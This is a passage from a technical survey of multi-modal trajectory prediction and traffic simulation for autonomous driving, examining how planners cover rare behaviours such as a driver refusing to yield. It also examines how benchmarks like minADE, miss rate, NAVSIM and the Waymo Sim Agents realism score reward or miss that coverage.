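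A model can also learn not to produce duplicates. Mode-as-Sequence, by Zhou and colleagues, predicts futures one after another. Training treats the first one close enough to the recording as correct and all the others as wrong, even a later one that is closer. Later futures therefore improve by moving away from what earlier ones cover.

On Waymo's validation data, with six predictions per vehicle, a standard decoder missed the recorded outcome in 15.4% of cases. Predicting in sequence reduced this to 15.0%, and the new training rule reduced it to 14.6%. The final position error of the closest prediction fell from 1.17 to 1.15 metres with sequential prediction, then rose to 1.19 metres with the new rule, so the rule improved coverage but slightly reduced precision.

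The number of predictions mattered far more. In a separate comparison, cutting them from six to three raised the miss rate from 12.1% to 19.7% for Mode-as-Sequence, and from 12.5% to 20.1% for an earlier model, QCNet. Once trained, Mode-as-Sequence can also predict more than six futures without retraining, and its error keeps falling, though by less each time. A planner could use this to list more futures at a busy junction than on an empty road.

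### Codes that fall out of use

In models that round the encoder's output to the nearest entry in a codebook, most entries can go unused, a problem called codebook collapse. *DynVLA* (Shang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a driving model that, before choosing an action, predicts codes for how the scene will change. The model's decoder also receives the current image, so it can reproduce most of the next one without the codes.

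One remedy, similar to SPLT's separation of ego and world, uses separate codebooks for the ego's motion and for everything else. A small network must recover the ego's recorded movement from the ego codes. Without that requirement, the model can confuse the ego driving forwards with the car ahead moving backwards. With the two codebooks and this requirement, the number of codes in use rose quickly during training.

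Dividing the set of codes also improved planning on NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded driving that scores plans out of 100 for safety, progress and comfort. The model scored 85.6 without codes, 85.8 with a single undivided set and 87.2 with the divided one. Dividing the set changed both how many codes the model used and what they meant, so it is unclear from these scores which change helped. In the published examples, inserting environment codes from one scene into another made the surrounding vehicles move as they had in the first scene.

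### Larger vocabularies and planners without anchors

Some planners avoid small lists by using a large vocabulary of short movements. *NativeDrive* (2026) describes each second of the ego vehicle's path with four codes from a codebook of 2,048, which allows about 1.8 × 10¹³ combinations per second. These combinations can represent almost any movement, but the model has to predict the right codes, and there are too many combinations for any planner to list.

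*AutoVLA-D* (2026) compares three ways of building such a vocabulary. With 384 entries, a model that output the codes directly scored between 85.27 and 87.58 on NAVSIM, while one that wrote coordinates as text scored 88.49. Text coordinates also scored higher than codebooks of 768 and 1,536 entries. The paper attributes the gap to both rounding error and the difficulty of predicting the codes, and recommends using the codes as an intermediate hint to a planner that outputs continuous paths.

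Many planners choose from a library of anchors, which are typical paths prepared in advance, but a suitable manoeuvre may fall between two of them. *Map-World* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) generates paths without a fixed list. It compresses the ego's recent motion and a rough guess of its intended path into one vector, copies the vector, adds different random noise to each copy, and decodes each into a path.

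| Planner | Candidate paths | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|
| VADv2 | 8,192 | 83.0 |
| Hydra-MDP | 8,192 | 86.5 |
| WoTE | 256 | 88.2 |
| DiffusionDrive | 20 | 88.1 |
| MAP-World | 10 | 88.8 |

These systems differ in much more than the number of candidates, and the score depends only on the path each planner finally picks. The table therefore shows that a planner can score well on this benchmark without a long list of candidates, but it does not show that a short list gives good coverage.

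MAP-World's candidate paths became hard to tell apart when there were ten of them, and with more than ten, Hu and colleagues saw mode collapse in some cases. Making the noise five times stronger separated the paths but lowered the score from 88.8 to 88.5. Noise spreads the paths without regard to which differences matter, so some of the added variety is probably poor driving.

Its world model has a more serious limitation for predicting other agents. It predicts the future scene for every candidate path, and training compares each prediction with the one recorded scene, weighting the error by the candidate's probability. If the ego drove on in the recording, the model is still trained to predict the recorded scene for a candidate in which the ego brakes. This encourages it to expect the same traffic whatever the ego does.

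### One path for each code

Even a code with the right meaning usually produces a single path. Suppose the code for "goes straight" brings an oncoming car to the crossing point after 3 seconds, while real drivers who go straight take 3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 seconds. If the ego plans to cross after 4 seconds, the oncoming car arrives one second earlier in the rollout, but about 4.8% of these real drivers would arrive later than 4 seconds. With the rewards of the merging example, a 4.8% chance of conflict makes the plan worth about −14 on average, while its predicted value is 10.

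Villaflor and colleagues train P2DBM to predict a normal distribution around each path, but the planner uses only the mean. It could instead sample positions from the distribution, though this would require more rollouts. SPLT does not have this option because its standard deviation is fixed at one and so does not reflect real variation. A safety margin is a simpler fix. In this example, a margin of 1.4 seconds would reduce the risk to 1%.

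Duplicated codes are partly useful because they represent some of the variation in timing that a single code leaves out. Four codes that all mean "goes straight" place the oncoming car at four different distances.

### Trying every code or drawing a few

Even if the model has a code for a refusal to yield, the planner must sample that code to consider the refusal. If each draw produces a behaviour with probability p, N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N.

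| Probability of the behaviour | Missed by 8 draws | Missed by 64 draws | Draws needed to include it 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% | 29 |
| 5% | 66% | 3.8% | 59 |
| 1% | 92% | 53% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% | 2,995 |

Enumeration tries every code once, however improbable, but it can produce a behaviour only if some code represents it. In the example of the oncoming car, none of the three codes represents turning off, so trying all three never produces that future.

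P2DBM enumerates only the ego's codes. When one other car matters most, such as the one behind the gap, the planner could use the same 64 rollouts to pair each of the ego's eight codes with each of that car's eight codes, drawing only the remaining vehicles' codes at random. This would test every ego code against every response the model has for that car. The planner would then weight each rollout by the predicted probability of that car's code, so that a rare refusal to yield would count less than a likely response. Enumerating a second car's codes as well would take 512 rollouts.

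## What do tests on recorded traffic show about coverage?

A recording of a merge shows only what the driver did that time. From the same start, a driver who made room might instead have closed the gap. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the web page of a public challenge in simulating traffic, the company only ever records one future for each history.

Recorded traffic shows only one future, so a test can check whether a model's list includes that future, but not whether the others could have happened. If a model predicts that a driver may refuse to yield and the driver yields, we can't tell from the recording whether the prediction was good coverage or a false alarm.

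### What the usual measures reward

The most common measures are distances, as Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues explain in *Closing the Loop* (2025). The minimum average displacement error, or minADE, takes a model's k predicted paths (usually six), finds the one closest to the recorded path, and averages the gap between them over time. The minimum final displacement error, minFDE, uses only the last position. The other predicted paths don't affect either measure, so a model isn't penalized for including futures that no driver would produce. It scores better by placing its paths where recorded paths most often end up.

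The miss rate is the share of recordings in which none of the k predicted paths ends within a set distance, such as two metres, of where the recorded path ends. With a two-metre threshold, an error of three metres counts the same as an error of thirty.

Mean average precision also uses the probability the model gives each predicted path. The program goes through the predictions from most to least probable, counts those near the recorded path as correct and the rest as false alarms, and measures how many false alarms the model makes in finding the recorded paths. Waymo's version does this separately for different shapes of path, such as going straight and turning left, and averages the results, so rare manoeuvres weigh as much as common ones. But a well-founded prediction that a driver may refuse to yield still counts as a false alarm each time the driver yields.

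Average log-likelihood penalises a model for missing a behaviour, because over enough recordings the model whose probabilities match the real frequencies scores best. Bouzidi and colleagues also report a version that scores only the best of the k predictions, which weakens the penalty for poor probabilities.

Each of these measures has a version for whole scenes. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) defines *joint* minADE as a measure of how well predictions fit several road users at the same time. The scene collision rate counts collisions between the simulated road users. Predictions score better on these versions when the road users' movements are compatible, but the recording still contains only one possible future.

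### A low error without the dangerous future

Suppose a log contains many merges. In 98% of them, the other driver yields and is equally likely to be anywhere on a 24-metre stretch of road eight seconds later. In the other 2%, the driver refuses to yield and ends up 6 metres beyond the front of that stretch. Model A spaces its six predictions evenly over the stretch. Model B uses five of its six predictions for yielding and one for refusing.

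The log-likelihood calculation treats each prediction as a bell curve with a standard deviation of two metres. Model A assigns equal probabilities to its six predictions, and model B assigns 2% to the refusal and divides the rest equally among its other predictions.

| | Model A: no refusal | Model B: one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Average final error, best of six | 1.14 m | 1.18 m |
| Recordings missed by more than 2 m | 2% | 16% |
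| Average log-likelihood (higher is better) | −3.41 | −3.30 |

Model A has the lower error and by far the lower miss rate, because a sixth prediction for yielding drivers improves its results on the 98% of recordings where the driver yields. Mean average precision would not separate out the refusals either, since drivers who yield and drivers who refuse both go straight. A planner using model A would meet a refusal in one merge out of 50, and none of its rollouts would include one.

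Model B scores better only on log-likelihood, and by just 0.1. This advantage shrinks if the bell curves are wider, because a wide curve around a yielding path gives some probability to the end position of a refusal to yield. A planner like P2DBM, which uses only the centre of each curve, would still never test a refusal.

### Several human-made futures from one start

Researchers can have people create the futures that recordings lack. In *The Garden of Forking Paths*, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2019) rebuilt seven scenes from real surveillance videos in the CARLA simulator and placed pedestrians where the videos showed them. They chose 127 pedestrians who could plausibly have gone to more than one place. Annotators watched the first five seconds of a scene, then steered the pedestrian to a given destination, such as a car or a building entrance, within 10.4 seconds. This produced 750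 paths, an average of 5.9 per pedestrian.

With J true futures from the same start, the error of the closest prediction becomes an average over all of them:

$$\text{minADE}_K = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\min_{k}\; d\big(Y^{j},\hat Y^{k}\big)$$

Here Yʲ is one of the true futures, Ŷᵏ is one of the K predictions, and d is the average distance between them. In the merging example, suppose people had created one future in which the driver yields and one in which the driver refuses. Measured by final position, the average error would be (1.0 + 8)/2 = 4.5 metres for model A and (1.2 + 0)/2 = 0.6 metres for model B. The ranking reverses because both futures now count equally.

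Liang and colleagues compared several predictors that had trained on real videos. The errors are in pixels, for the best of 20 predictions.

| Method | Slanted camera view | View from above |
|---|---|---|
| Multiverse, their own model | 168.9 | 157.7 |
| Social GAN (better version), 20 different samples | 187.1 | 172.7 |
| Next, one path repeated 20 times | 186.6 | 166.9 |
| Straight-line extrapolation, repeated 20 times | 213.2 | 197.6 |

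Social GAN, a model designed to produce varied futures, did no better with 20 samples than a good single prediction. Its samples differed, but apparently seldom in the ways people's choices did. Multiverse assigns probabilities to a grid of locations, then searches for distinct paths, penalizing similar ones. It also failed to cover some of what people did. In one example it missed the direction a person took, which Liang and colleagues attributed to too little diversity in its samples.

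The dataset covers pedestrians. Liang and colleagues gave the annotators their destinations, so the futures do not represent what people would do unprompted. The dataset can show that a model left out a plausible choice, but not how often people make that choice. The other people and cars replay their recorded movements, and only paths without a collision were kept. A similar dataset for merging would need people to steer both cars, some of them told to hurry, and it still would not show how often drivers refuse to yield in real traffic.

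### Counting behaviours across many scenes

Comparing many scenes can show how often drivers behave a certain way, even though each recording shows only one outcome. If 3% of recorded drivers refuse to yield, about 3% of simulated drivers in similar situations should too. With enough encounters, this comparison would expose a model that never predicts a refusal. Among the 351 pairs of vehicles that Hugenholtz and colleagues picked out in nuScenes, a rate of 3% would mean about ten refusals. At 0.3%, there is a 35% chance that the recordings would contain none, in which case a model that never predicts a refusal would look correct.

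The totals can also match when the predictions are wrong in individual scenes. Suppose drivers refuse 6% of merges in dense traffic and none in light traffic, and half of all merges happen in each. A model that predicts 3% everywhere gets the total right but underestimates the risk in dense traffic by half.

Most published comparisons of this kind measure simpler things than yielding. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) tests its traffic simulator on nuPlan, a planning benchmark built from more than 1,300 hours of recorded driving. It measures how far the distributions of acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) in simulated traffic are from those in the recordings. AutoWorld scored 0.266 and the next best model 0.318, where lower is better. Its simulated road users also collided less often, at a rate of 8.1% against about 24%. A simulator could match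 the recorded accelerations and still have drivers yield in the wrong situations.

### The realism score of the Sim Agents Challenge

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used test that compares simulated and recorded traffic scene by scene. Each entry receives about one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The simulation must be closed-loop, meaning that the entry moves all the road users in steps of a tenth of a second and uses their new positions to generate the next step.

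The program then measures features of each road user's movement. The 2023 version has nine, including speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions and leaving the road. For each feature, it builds a histogram from the 32 versions and looks up the probability of each recorded value. The result for one feature is

$$m = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big)$$

where p_t is the probability of the recorded value at step t. The realism score is a weighted average of these results over all features and scenes. In the 2023 version, collisions and road departures each counted twice as much as any other feature. The 2025 version added red-light violations.

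A simulator that lists varied futures does better on this score than one that repeats its most likely one. Montali and colleagues turned the predictor Wayformer into a simulator by running it repeatedly during a rollout. It scored 11% higher with 32 varied rollouts than with 32 identical ones.

The way the score averages over scenes weakens this for rare events, however. Take scenes with one scored car, which collides in a share p of the recordings, and a model that makes it collide in a share q of the simulations. The average result for the collision feature is

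$$p\,q + (1-p)(1-q).$$

If the probability of a collision is 3%, a model with the correct frequency scores 0.942, while a model in which no car ever collides scores 0.970. This happens because the score averages probabilities across scenes. A log-likelihood would average their logarithms and penalize the second model severely. For any yes-or-no event that happens less than half the time, a model that leaves the event out will likewise score higher than one with the correct frequency. Montali and colleagues noted that several teams had added steps to remove collisions, and that this could also remove real behaviour from the simulation, since some real drivers are distracted.

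Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, examined the score with artificial entries and found further problems:

- The histograms pool all time steps, so the score ignores when something happens. A driver who slows before the ego merges and one who slows afterwards can have the same histogram of speeds, although only the first has made room.
- Collisions and road departures make up half of the score, and the program records only whether each happened at least once. Adding one collision to each of 32 otherwise perfect rollouts cut the score from 0.82 to 0.57. Adding many collisions to a single rollout barely changed it.
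- The recordings contain labelling errors. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2% of the recorded paths included a collision and 16.3% left the road, and Cornelisse considers almost all of the collisions to be mistakes in the data.

Because of these errors, an imaginary driver that copied the recorded human exactly but never collided or left the road scored only 0.72, which would have placed it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. Small differences between good simulators are therefore hard to interpret, and they are weak evidence of whether a simulator includes a rare refusal to yield.

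### Whole paths and movement token by token

Many entries in the 2023 challenge adapted predictors that choose one of a few whole paths for each road user. Newer models mostly generate movement one piece at a time, as a language model generates text. SMART, the model that *INTERACT* conditions on the ego's plan, has a vocabulary of short movements, or tokens. At each step it predicts a probability for every token, draws one for each road user, and predicts the next step from the updated scene.

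The two designs have opposite strengths in coverage. A token model can produce a driver who hesitates and then goes without a separate code for that sequence. But it has no variable for the driver's intention that a planner could set to "refuses to yield", so the planner can only sample rollouts, which may not include a refusal. If each rollout has a 1% chance of including one, 32 rollouts will miss it 72% of the time.

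The realism scores favour tokens. The table shows scores that Pourkeshavarz and colleagues collected under the challenge's rules.

| Model | Type | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| AutoWorld | Continuous movement, generated from noise | 0.7865 |
| DecompGAIL | Fine-tuned with a learned reward for realism | 0.7864 |
| SMART-R1 | Token model, fine-tuned by reinforcement learning | 0.7858 |
| RLFTSim | Fine-tuned by reinforcement learning | 0.7857 |
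| TrajTok | Token model | 0.7852 |
| CAT-K | Token model, fine-tuned on its own rollouts | 0.7846 |
| SMART | Token model | 0.7814 |

The top six scores differ by less than 0.002. A few of these models are also trained on an objective close to the score. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduced SMART-R1, which adds reinforcement learning to a token model, and *RLFTSim* (2026) uses a reward built from the realism score. A model trained on the score will also learn behavior that the score wrongly rewards, such as leaving out rare collisions. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company is not holding formal challenges in 2026 but is keeping the leaderboards open.

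*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) describes a simulator whose latent variables let the user steer how road users behave. Of the models compared here, its latent variables are the most similar to a planner's codes. It scored 0.7145 on the 2025 test, compared with 0.7855 for SMART-R1. Most of the gap came from collisions and road departures. This fits with small errors building up over eight seconds, because the model trained on whole recorded paths and never on its own rollouts. Montali and colleagues saw the same problem in 2023. When Wayformer repeated its most probable path, it scored 0.575 if it replanned twice a second but 0.338 if it replanned ten times a second. The winner of the 2023 challenge was the only entry that trained in closed loop.

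The gap is therefore due at least as much to the training method as to the difference between codes and tokens. A fair comparison would train both kinds of model in closed loop on the same data. Even the rule-based traffic simulator SUMO scored a respectable 0.653 on the 2024 version of this scale, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

### Pushing AutoWorld's samples apart

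AutoWorld addresses coverage directly, by making its samples differ from one another. It first predicts which parts of the surrounding space will be occupied, using a world model that trained on laser scans without labels. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into movement in small steps, then generates paths for all the road users. At both stages, the program adds a push towards variety based on a determinant, a number computed from how similar the samples are. For two samples with similarity s, between 0 and 1, the quantity that it increases is

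$$\frac{1-s^2}{4-s^2}.$$

This is 0.25 when the samples have nothing in common, 0.06 when s = 0.9, and 0 when they are identical. Each sample also has a quality weight. A generated path gets a lower weight if it collides with something, moves in an impossible way or leaves the road, which keeps the samples from spreading into unrealistic paths.

On Waymo's more interactive scenes, AutoWorld scored 0.7746 with the push and 0.7597 without it. This gain of 0.015 is many times larger than the gaps at the top of the leaderboard, and suggests that some of the added futures matched what people really did. Removing the laser-based world model lowered the score more, to 0.7472.

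Pourkeshavarz and colleagues also used the simulator to create dangerous situations by steering one road user towards a collision with a planner-controlled ego vehicle. Collisions occurred in 34.6% of attempts without the push towards variety and 41.8% with it, and the variance of the impact speeds rose from 1.27 to 4.58. Such a test can show that a model can produce a dangerous future when steered towards one, but not whether it would do so unprompted, or with what probability.

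The simulator also has to respond to a car it does not control, called the ego. When a rule-based planner drove the ego, it collided with other road users in 10.5% of cases in AutoWorld, compared with 34.5% in Nexus, an earlier simulator. With a learned planner, the rates were 13.1% and 38.3%. The lower rates may mean that AutoWorld's drivers react more sensibly, or that they give way too readily. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues did not measure how often their simulated drivers yield compared with real ones.

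### Reporting rare events separately

An average over all scenes hides what happens in the hardest ones, so some researchers report those separately. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy by having copies of it drive among one another for the equivalent of about 60 years. A penalty kept its behaviour close to that of a small model trained to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. The researchers then placed the policy among replayed human drivers and counted the collisions it caused.

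| Policy | Realism score | Collisions it caused |
|---|---|---|
| SMART, trained on 52 days of human driving | 0.755 | 1.6% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving | 0.725 | 0.7% |
| Self-play without human driving | 0.680 | 2.1% |

SMART moved most like the recorded drivers but caused more than twice as many collisions as the policy with 30 minutes of human data. This is a reason not to rely on the realism score when judging a policy that drives a car. A simulator of other people, however, should include drivers who make mistakes as often as people do.

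A single average collision rate does not show how policies do in difficult scenes or how severe their collisions are. On the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, the collision rate of the policies with human data rose from about 0.7% to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Some of these collisions were hardly avoidable, since a replayed car does not react to the ego's position and may cut in. Cornelisse and colleagues also found that 23.3% of collisions without human data involved a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, at which serious injury becomes much more likely, compared with 2.0% with human data.

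The same kind of report would suit predictors of other drivers. A researcher could select the recordings in which a driver refused to yield and measure how often one of the listed futures came close to what the driver did. In the merging example, model A would miss all of the refusals and model B would miss none. Enough such cases are hard to find. Montali and colleagues note that Waymo's dataset has few examples of rare driving events, and suggest adding more collisions and close calls.

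### Do better prediction scores give better driving?

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found a large gap between prediction scores on recorded traffic and driving performance, which weakens the case for using those scores in place of tests of coverage. The error of the best of several predictions did reflect driving performance better than the error of a single prediction.

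The results of later comparisons depend on the measure used. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for planners scored both on recordings and in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop CARLA benchmark with 220 short routes. They compared the scores using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the planners in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. For distance from the recorded path, they report −0.36 over seven planners, but the seven pairs of results they list give −0.14. Both values are too weak to show a relation in such a small sample.

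The NAVSIM score did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 over eight planners. Its progress component alone reached 0.83, and its collision component only 0.45. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight but came fifth in closed-loop driving, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. *iPad* (2025) compared 20 saved stages of one planner's training and found that stages that did better on collision measures from recordings drove worse in closed loop, perhaps because the recorded cars could not react.

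Prediction error and driving performance are more closely related within one family of models. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) found that closed-loop failures fell steadily with more training compute, much as prediction error did. Gains from adding data to a fixed design level off sooner, at about 20,000 scenes for an imitation model in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026). These studies show that a better-trained version of the same model usually drives better, but they don't test whether a model with lower error also covers more behaviours.

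Bouzidi and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing a planner with a list of futures. They paired several predictors, each giving six possible paths per road user, with a planner that used only the most probable path and a contingency planner that used all six. They tested the pairs on 50 interactive scenes from nuPlan, in which all other road users replayed their recorded movements. The driving score runs from 0 to 1.

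| Predictor | Best-of-six error | Driving score, most probable path only | Driving score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded future, known in advance | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini, with 86% fewer parameters | 0.64 m | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Autobot | 0.60 m | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| Simple extrapolation of speed and turning | 2.23 m | 0.697 | 0.748 |

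The learned predictor with the lowest error did not give the best driving with either planner. How the planner used the list of predicted paths mattered more. The contingency planner, which used all six paths, scored higher than the planner that used one path with every predictor. The learned predictors improved on simple extrapolation only with the contingency planner. With MTR-Mini, the contingency planner scored within 0.03 of a planner that knew the future, and its collision rate was 2%, compared with 16% for the planner that used one path.

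This is good evidence that listing several futures helps among recorded human drivers. It is weaker evidence that the six paths covered the important behaviours, because 50 scenes contain few surprises and a 2% collision rate means a collision in only one of them. The predictors also did not take the ego vehicle's plan into account. SPLT and P2DBM hold codes fixed and let other vehicles respond, but their driving results come from the CARLA simulator, so the direct evidence for that kind of planner comes from simulation.

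Replaying recordings would not settle the question for P2DBM. Montali and colleagues point out that replayed road users seem far too aggressive because they never depart from their recorded route, while rule-based ones are too accommodating. For example, a planner that merges expecting another driver to make room would hit a replayed car, even though the real driver would have braked.
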